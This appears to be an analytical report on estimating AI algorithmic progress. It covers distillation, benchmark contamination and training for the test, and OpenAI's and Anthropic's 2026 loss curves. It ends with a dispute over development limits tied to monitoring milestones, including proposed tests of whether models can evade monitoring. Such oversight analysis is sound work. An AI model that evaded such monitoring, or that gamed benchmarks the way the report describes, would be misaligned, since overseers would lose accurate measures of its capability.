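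Distillation can use compute more efficiently than ordinary training if a suitable teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. Even then, the advantage lasts only up to a certain amount of compute, which increases with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because a model with enough data can learn from the text everything that its size allows. If the teacher is too far ahead, the student can't imitate it well and may end up worse than with a weaker teacher.

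The effect of distillation also shows up in loss, which is what these experiments measured. Loss-based studies miss it partly because of how they select models. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study excluded models trained on a stronger model's outputs, while Scher's analysis included them.

The compute needed to run the teacher can cancel out the compute that distillation saves. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small students on books, with teachers of three sizes. Students needed less data with distillation, but when the compute for running the teacher was included, distillation was less efficient than ordinary training in two of the three cases. This comparison left out the compute for training the teachers.

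The compute savings seem larger in post-training. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that on-policy distillation could match the results of reinforcement learning with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*. In distillation, a teacher model gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning may give only one piece of feedback for a whole attempt, such as whether the final answer was right. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

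The tenfold saving depends on having a teacher that can already do the task. If the teacher learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the student's developer avoids repeating that training, but distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the teacher that way in the first place.

### When distillation counts as progress

Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on what the estimate is for. If it is meant to show how much compute a later developer needs to match an existing model, distillation is real progress and it makes sense to leave out the teacher's training. Regulators also need this figure, as long as small developers can get access to a teacher's outputs.

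An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability level unaided has to include the teacher's training. In an example from Epoch AI, the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation lets later models match the best existing one with less compute, but it doesn't let anyone reach a higher level with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying the compute of the next frontier run by an efficiency gain that came from distillation would therefore overestimate the new model's capability.

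The effect of distillation on the cost of running models is simpler. Developers train the teacher once, while users can run the student billions of times, so the saving on each answer is real whoever trained the teacher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes, but doesn't test, that distillation is the main reason the price of a given benchmark score has been falling about threefold a year after adjustments. On this account, small models improve as their teachers do, and can then replace larger models on tasks they couldn't do before.

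It is unclear how much distillation contributes to the fast estimates for training compute. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is a factor of 6 per year excluding models known to be distilled, and a factor of 5 including them. If distillation were the main cause, excluding those models should have lowered the estimate. For this reason, Epoch AI isn't fully convinced that distillation and synthetic data can explain the fast estimates.

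But the exclusion only works for models whose developers disclose their methods. Estimates like Scher's may also be more affected by distillation, because they track low-compute records, which small distilled models could easily set.

Some leading models may also have learned from teacher models. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. In Kaplan's comparison, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same base-model loss. If GPT-4.5 was one of o3's teachers, some of that gain came from GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run and lower loss, which the figures for o3 don't include, rather than from progress in post-training.

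## How much comes from contamination and training for the test?

A benchmark can influence only models trained after its publication. Later models have had more exposure to it, so they can reach a given score with less compute even if their training methods are no more efficient. Shah gave this as one reason to think Scher's rates are too high.

Leaked test questions seem to explain little of the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based estimates. Training on similar questions explains more, perhaps 15–25% of the gap between Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 times a year and Scher's estimate of 16 times. Too little information is public about the newest closed models to estimate this training's effect on them.

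### How a benchmark influences training

Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers are in the training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Developers often search their data for exact matches with test questions, but this can miss paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work.

Training on the test task means training a model on the same kind of problem as the test, but not on the test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents. The researchers compared every task with 3,251 benchmark questions, looking for exact matches, near-copies and similar meanings. This can catch shared questions, but the training tasks still teach much the same kind of work that one of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, tests.

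Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by choosing the methods that score best on it. Part of the resulting gain is luck. If 20 equally good training recipes have scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the top one will score about 0.9 points above its true level on average. The rest of the gain may be real but can be specific to the benchmark. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the developers of DCLM-Baseline, a filter for web text, chose their examples of good text by repeatedly testing candidates against benchmarks.

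Contamination and training for the test can raise scores while adding almost nothing to a model's training compute. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 30 million tokens of practice questions three times takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining it on 2 trillion tokens. If a score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute adds about 3 points. Gaining 3 points a year from familiarity with the test would then look like a doubling of efficiency every year.

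### Giving every model the same practice

It is hard to find out what a developer trained a model on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) avoided this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to the pretraining data. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

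The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot, the newer ones improved much less, and the newer models' lead disappeared. On five harder benchmarks, the same practice material removed only part of the lead in some cases:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal practice (points) |
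|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | Within 0.5 of zero |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | Within 0.5 of zero |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | Within 0.2 of zero |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant. Practice that matched those tests more closely might have reduced the leads further. MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer choices, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro choices to four, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

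Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the format. Models normally see the four answers and pick a letter. When the researchers instead took the answer text that the model gave the highest probability, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point. Newer models had no lead on ARC and HellaSwag, but they gained leads of 12 and 11 points when the researchers turned these benchmarks into lettered multiple-choice tests. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

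The effect on estimates of algorithmic progress can be very large at low scores. Without fine-tuning on practice examples, the older models began to beat random guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they needed only about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In a study that tracks the least compute needed to beat a low score, this would appear as a 23-fold gain in efficiency, even though pretraining hadn't changed. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on 320,000 examples lowered the compute threshold about 17-fold.

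Taken literally, the results imply no efficiency gain on MMLU and GSM8K between the older and newer models, which is less than even the loss-based rate predicts. One likely reason is that many developers of newer models gave up some training efficiency by training small models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. For example, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute and about a ninth of the parameters.

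The study's newest models are from June 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it can't show how much training for the test contributed to later progress.

### Do reasoning models keep their lead?

In a March 2026 follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel applied the same idea to models fine-tuned for reasoning, replacing the practice material with two short rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round uses a single question with a known answer. The second uses the benchmark's questions without their answers and rewards the model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts.

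In published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model. The lead almost vanished after every version had gone through the procedure. Fine-tuning had raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's reported score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 0.6% to 50.0%. After the procedure, the base model scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned one 46.3%.

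The exceptions were models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. These models kept a consistent advantage, which fits the idea that distillation from a strong model adds something that brief training for the test can't.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The shrinking leads are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the procedure is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and may teach the base model some of the same skills. To test for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This makes memorisation of particular questions unlikely, but the training could still have taught the model the format, how to solve the problems, or both.

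They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could disadvantage models that reason at length. The main comparisons used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading models.

Still, benchmark scores seem to be more informative when models have had equal practice. The rank correlation between models' results on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after practice was equalized. Both tests are meant to measure mathematical ability, so they should rank models similarly. Much of the earlier difference in rankings apparently came from how familiar each model was with each test's format.

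### New questions of the same kind

A more direct test for contamination is to write new questions and see whether models score lower on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, named the set GSM1k, and kept it private.

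The comparison is only fair if the new problems are about as hard as the old ones. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. When people saw one new problem among four old ones, they identified it 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large, the strongest in its family, was the only Mistral model without a drop. It seems unlikely that Mistral removed the test questions from the training data of only its largest model, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems in general even if they have seen some of the answers.

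Leaked questions were probably only part of the cause even for the models whose scores fell. Models that assigned a higher probability to the original test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorisation. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned those questions a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their training data contained a few test questions.

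GSM1k can't detect training on the test task, because it contains the same kind of problem as GSM8K. A model that has practised thousands of school word problems should do well on both. The small drops among the leading models are therefore compatible with the 19-point lead that disappeared when models had equal practice. The small drops show that these models can solve new problems of a familiar kind, but the models might still do worse on an unfamiliar kind.

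### The problems with SWE-bench Verified

Contamination may matter more for newer benchmarks built from public code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

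OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features the model hadn't been asked to add. These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

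Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2, for example, produced the exact fix for one task when given only a short piece of its description.

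Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention will reject most correct solutions, but a model that remembers the original fix can pass. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memorization could therefore account for an increase of that size, although some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses.

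This is a good reason to distrust recent gains on SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show that most earlier progress was false, because earlier scores were far below the range where the flawed tasks matter most. It also makes the software engineering estimate in *The Price of Progress* more uncertain, since that estimate uses this benchmark.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

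### A benchmark that few developers train for

If training for particular tasks drives much of the recent progress, scores should rise more slowly on tasks that developers don't train for. WeirdML gives this idea some support, because it was the only measure in Epoch AI's study that didn't accelerate when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI combined models' results on the second version of WeirdML into one index, correcting for random guessing and for the highest achievable score on each task.

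Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under WeirdML's strict limits, but an acceleration could also have gone undetected because there is little earlier data.

It is also possible that reasoning models improved in general but could not make full use of their new abilities with only five attempts at each task. That would make WeirdML a poor test of how well skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Either way, the index kept rising steadily, so models also improved at tasks that developers probably weren't targeting. Epoch AI measured changes in the speed of progress, not in compute efficiency, so the result can't be converted into a yearly factor.

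### Does practice teach real skills?

Training a model for a kind of task isn't cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to runners training at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. People who use a model for mathematics benefit from its training on mathematics problems, and a method that teaches a useful skill with little compute is algorithmic progress.

The GSM1k results support this view. Phi-2's original score exaggerated its ability but mostly reflected real skill. Its accuracy fell by 6% on the new problems, yet it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

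Whether the skill transfers to other tasks is a separate question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested this by ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and training models on the top tenth. One version selected text similar to a group of ten common benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and another selected text similar to 39 others. Average scores for models with 7 billion parameters were:

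| Training text | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the ten common benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Selected for the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline, which uses a strong general filter, selecting text for the ten benchmarks raised the average score on them by 1.7 points but lowered the average on the others by 2.1. Selecting for the 39 benchmarks didn't lower the average on the ten it hadn't targeted. Narrow targeting therefore improved some abilities at the expense of others, while broad targeting was at least as good as the general filter.

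Leaked questions didn't cause these gains. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the average by only 0.2 points, and selecting text by its similarity to the test questions worked no better than selecting it by its similarity to separate training questions.

The more closely a benchmark resembles real work, the less reason we have to subtract gains due to training for the test from an estimate of progress. Skill at fixing bugs is valuable even if a developer trained the model on it in order to raise a benchmark score, whereas skill at picking a letter in a multiple-choice test is almost useless outside such tests.

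### A rough estimate of the contribution

Two of these studies allow a rough estimate. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, models trained on text selected for the ten benchmarks performed as well as models trained with 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute on text chosen by the best existing filters. The estimate comes from over 500 models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP.

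Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured newer models' lead in points, so converting it to compute requires assuming how many points extra compute adds. If, for example, ten times the compute adds 25 points on MMLU and 40 on GSM8K, the leads of 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K would be equivalent to about 2 and 3 times as much compute.

Scher's data cover about two and a half years. If developers went from little targeting to a lot of it once during that time, a total gain of 1.8 to 3 times would equal about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. Scher's rate of 16 is 5.7 times the loss-based rate of 2.8, so training for the test would account for roughly 15–25% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

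The true share could be larger because the calculation assumes a single change in practice, whereas developers may have trained more intensively for benchmark-like tasks every year, especially once reinforcement learning became common. Benchmark results had also already helped improve the filters used for comparison. The gain over unfiltered text was 4.7-fold, but that includes ordinary improvements in quality that help with most tasks.

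The earlier factors already include some of the effect of contamination and training for the test, so this effect isn't a separate factor to multiply with them. Patel and Han's gain from better data includes the effect of filters that developers chose based on benchmark scores, and Ivanov's 52% includes the effect of any post-training aimed at benchmarks.

Results on GSM1k suggest that contamination had an effect close to zero on the school mathematics scores of the leading models of 2024, but there is no comparable figure across the benchmarks in a current capability index. Outsiders also can't measure how much scores rise because developers choose methods by their benchmark results, since developers rarely publish the methods they rejected. The largest unknown is how much reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble benchmarks raises scores, because the leading developers disclose neither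 the tasks nor the compute they use to train on them.

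## Can loss improve faster than benchmark scores?

Loss can improve faster than benchmark scores, and at OpenAI it has done so since early 2026. For the previous three years, the loss of its base models barely fell while their benchmark scores climbed. The loss is now falling several times faster than before, but the capability indices are still improving at their old rate.

### OpenAI's loss figures

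The figures that Pachocki published in November 2026 cover OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out code from the company's own codebase. The first two losses below come from overfeed.news and the others from 机器之心:

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
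| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models stayed near GPT-4's loss through GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025. *Don't Worry About the Vase* says loss began improving again with GPT-5.3.

In their analysis for METR on 24 November, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the figures. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out the internal model. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper, because its loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's in the same month.

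Other ways of fitting the trend make the recent fall 4 to 10 times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because the second trend line covers only about nine months. Even a fourfold speedup is large, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has a matching break.

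### What the fall is worth in compute

The formula for turning a fall in loss into a compute factor, explained earlier, can show roughly how big the change is. It needs a floor and an exponent, and both are assumptions here. I.e., this is an illustration, not an estimate. With an exponent of 0.15, as in the Chinchilla results, and a starting loss of 0.90, the compute factors are:

| Assumed floor | Fall of 0.022 (one year at the old rate) | Fall from 0.90 to 0.76 | Fall of 0.156 (one year at the new rate) |
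|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 18 | 27 |

The fall from about GPT-4o's level to GPT-6.2 Astra's is therefore equivalent to 6 or 18 times as much compute, depending on the floor. A floor of 0.6 would make it 66 times.

These factors include gains from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms, so they aren't rates of algorithmic progress. If OpenAI used three times as much compute to train the newer model, better algorithms and data would account for a factor of 2 with the lower floor, or 6 with the higher one. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms.

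The factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year in the first column is also odd, because it should include any growth in compute but is well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3 for algorithms alone. OpenAI probably used its efficiency gains to make base models smaller and cheaper instead of lowering loss. A series of released models reflects what the developer decided to build, so estimating algorithmic progress from it also requires knowing how much compute the models used.

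A similar calculation shows roughly how large a break in trend to expect in the capability indices. By the earlier conversions, ten times the compute adds about 9 to 14 points to the ECI. The old rate of loss improvement would have contributed 1 to 2 points a year, and the new rate 8 to 20. The highest ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If everything else had continued as before, the score should now be rising by roughly 21 to 32 points a year.

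A sevenfold acceleration in loss should produce roughly a 1.5-fold to 2.3-fold acceleration in the index, because falling loss was only a small part of the earlier progress. Over nine months, that would put the best models 5 to 13 points above the old trend. A 13-point difference would be hard to miss, since it is almost a year of normal progress, but 5 points could easily be hidden by noise, in which case there may not be much to explain.

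### Better use of output tokens

On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a possible explanation in a research note. Techkoll points out that METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports, and that they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

The researchers think models differ in two ways that affect benchmark scores. One is how well the base model predicts text, which the loss measures. The other is how effectively the finished model uses extra output tokens, for example to work through a problem in steps. The ECI and the MCI both allow flexible use of output tokens, so a model that uses them better scores higher even if its base model is no better. They think the balance between these two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

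This explains the years before 2026 well, when OpenAI's reasoning models pulled far ahead of GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

It explains 2026 less completely. For the indices to stay on trend while the loss fell faster, progress in using output tokens must have slowed at about the same time, by about enough to offset the extra gains from better prediction. Suppose better prediction used to contribute 2 of the 14 points a year and now contributes 10. The contribution from better use of tokens would have to drop from 12 points a year to 4 to keep the total the same. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from longer reasoning had run out, but showing that either happened would require separate evidence.

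One way to test the hypothesis is to score the same models with a short, fixed limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have risen slowly until early 2026 and much faster since.

### Could the indices hide an acceleration?

Capabilities may also have accelerated without the indices showing it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that capability indices may be biased towards straight-line trends. People write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. Both could smooth out a change in pace.

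The bias can't be overwhelming, because Epoch AI found that the ECI trend changed slope when reasoning models arrived in 2024. But a break caused by reasoning may show up more clearly in these indices than one caused by pretraining, since so many of the benchmarks are mathematics and programming tests that reward reasoning.

The trend line also depends on whose models it follows. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models led after 2024 and that Anthropic's have since overtaken them. A trend through the highest scores from any developer could therefore miss an acceleration at OpenAI, because OpenAI's models would no longer determine the line. This objection would be weaker against a comparison that used only OpenAI's scores.

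OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which gives it a reason to think that the lower loss matters. Standard benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved, so they might capture little of this ability. But one company's description of its best model doesn't establish a trend, and the mathematical results also depended on whatever training came after pretraining.

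### Delayed pretraining gains

A simpler explanation for the break in loss is that OpenAI had two years of improvements waiting to be used. In another set of LessWrong comments, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

The argument relies on public information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. According to gw, it was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once the company fixed those problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that it had been unable to use for pretraining.

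A series of progressively larger training runs, some of them possibly overlapping, could plausibly have fit between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. gw estimates that five to six months passed between the two models, and the largest training runs last three to four months by outside estimates.

If gw is right, the steep line since February 2026 overstates the underlying speed of progress and the flat line before it understates it, so an average over both periods would be more informative. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.143 in two and a half years, or about 0.057 a year. That is 2.6 times METR's earlier rate, but only a little over a third of the later one. Some of the fall would come from the unused computing capacity, which isn't algorithmic progress.

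If the hypothesis is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. There is no sign of a slowdown yet in the internal model's loss, but one model isn't enough evidence to settle the question. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate, in seven months at the average rate since GPT-4o, and in a year and a half at the old rate.

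I find the delay a convincing explanation for the shape of the loss curve, although gw doesn't claim to know that it is true. But it doesn't explain why the indices didn't accelerate when the delayed gains arrived. A new base model should still make the finished model better, however long the research behind it took.

A lag in post-training might help explain the mismatch. OpenAI had tuned its post-training to one generation of base models for two years, and it may need time to get as much out of a very different one. dprkay guesses that algorithmic progress takes perhaps three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training, but that delay can't cause the mismatch directly, since a released model's loss and index score both belong to the same date.

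### Problems with the test

The break could also come partly from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens are probably a bit longer, which raises the loss per token.

If the new tokenizer cuts the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would equal 0.859 per old token, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. Correcting for this would show more improvement in the flat years and make the break smaller. It wouldn't remove the steep fall in 2026, which happened long after GPT-4o, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

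The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but unlikely. A small test set distorts comparisons between models less than one might expect, because every model is tested on the same text, including any unusually easy or hard passages. The greater risk is that performance on this text isn't representative of performance elsewhere.

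Measuring loss only on code could matter more. Raschka mentions that developers still adjust the share of code in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, or trained on code more like its own, its test loss would fall quickly while the model's predictions of other text improved much less. There would then be little reason to expect a general capability index to accelerate, and no other explanation would be needed.

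The best available check is Ivanov's comparison of code with other kinds of text, described earlier. It is reassuring but indirect, because it used open-weight models and concerned the rise in ECI at a given perplexity, not how fast perplexity fell. It suggests that code is generally a reasonable choice of test text, but it can't show whether OpenAI changed its training data in early 2026. OpenAI could answer that by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

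Changes in training can also affect the loss. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, include how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, and training objectives besides next-token prediction. These can make the loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. If OpenAI used such methods before 2026 and then dropped them, the loss would improve more than the finished models did, but there is no sign that this happened.

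### Anthropic's loss figures

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. These are the main figures in 机器之心's account, with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index for the newer models:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 – February 2025 | 0.279 | 130–140.5 |
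| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

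Claude's losses are much lower than GPT's, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts code better. Each company tests its models on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, and some code is far more repetitive than other code. The companies also report loss in different units, and a loss of 0.90 per token is about 0.26 per character if the average token is 3.5 characters. For these reasons, only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

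Anthropic's curve bends less. The sharp fall in 2026 that 机器之心 describes depends mostly on the internal models. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in just over three years, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in the autumn, it fell by 0.013. That is between 0.02 and 0.03 a year, at most about one and a half times the earlier rate. If the November internal model is the endpoint instead, the rate is about 0.043 a year, roughly double the rate before April. Comparing released models before April with an internal model afterwards exaggerates the change, because the internal model is ahead of anything Anthropic had released.

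These rates come from a few endpoints, and fitting every model could give somewhat different rates. METR reached a similar conclusion when it updated its November analysis. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That supports gw's explanation, since a company without a two-year stall in pretraining would have no backlog to release and no sharp break.

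Anthropic's benchmark progress, on the other hand, did accelerate. METR estimated that the company's AECI scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks that AI assistance with research probably caused much of the gain, but it found no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

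The size of the acceleration depends on how you draw the trend lines. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model, and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. Starting the new trend ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. Anthropic's index sped up in both versions, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

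OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster without a visible break in the indices, while Anthropic's index accelerated months before any clear change in its loss. Loss and capability are also only loosely related within Anthropic's figures. The August internal model and Fable 5.2 have almost the same loss, at 0.238 and 0.237, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher. Opus 5.5 also scores higher than the August internal model, despite having a worse loss.

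## Which estimate says more about useful capability?

A capability index is probably a better guide than loss to what a finished model can usefully do, though loss is better for judging the quality of its base model. But nobody seems to have tested which better predicts practical results, such as hours of work saved. The fullest argument about their merits comes from a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 over how to limit AI development.

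In the post that published OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki also proposed common limits for developers, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan replied 12 days later that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. Both companies want to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight.

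### The case for perplexity

机器之心 lists four reasons for Pachocki's choice of perplexity. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It can also give early warning of abilities that no test has revealed yet. Finally, developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

Loss and capability indexes both summarize performance on varied material in one number, which is an advantage over a single benchmark. Loss covers a wider range of material than an index, though average loss may hardly change when models improve at a rare but valuable kind of task.

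Benchmark saturation is a stronger argument for loss. Developers can always collect fresh text to measure loss on, but a harder benchmark needs new problems with reliable answers. METR has had this trouble with its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones as models improved. Loss also has a limit, its floor, but nobody knows where it is. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's own post mentions this difficulty.

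Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is a much weaker guide to which abilities will appear. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A fall in loss is a good reason to test a model, but finding out which abilities it has gained still requires running the tests.

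Loss can be measured before a model is finished, which is the one advantage a capability index can't match. This matters to a developer deciding whether to go ahead with post-training. For this reason, according to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early-warning measure and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What a limit on loss would miss

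Kaplan's most important objection is that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

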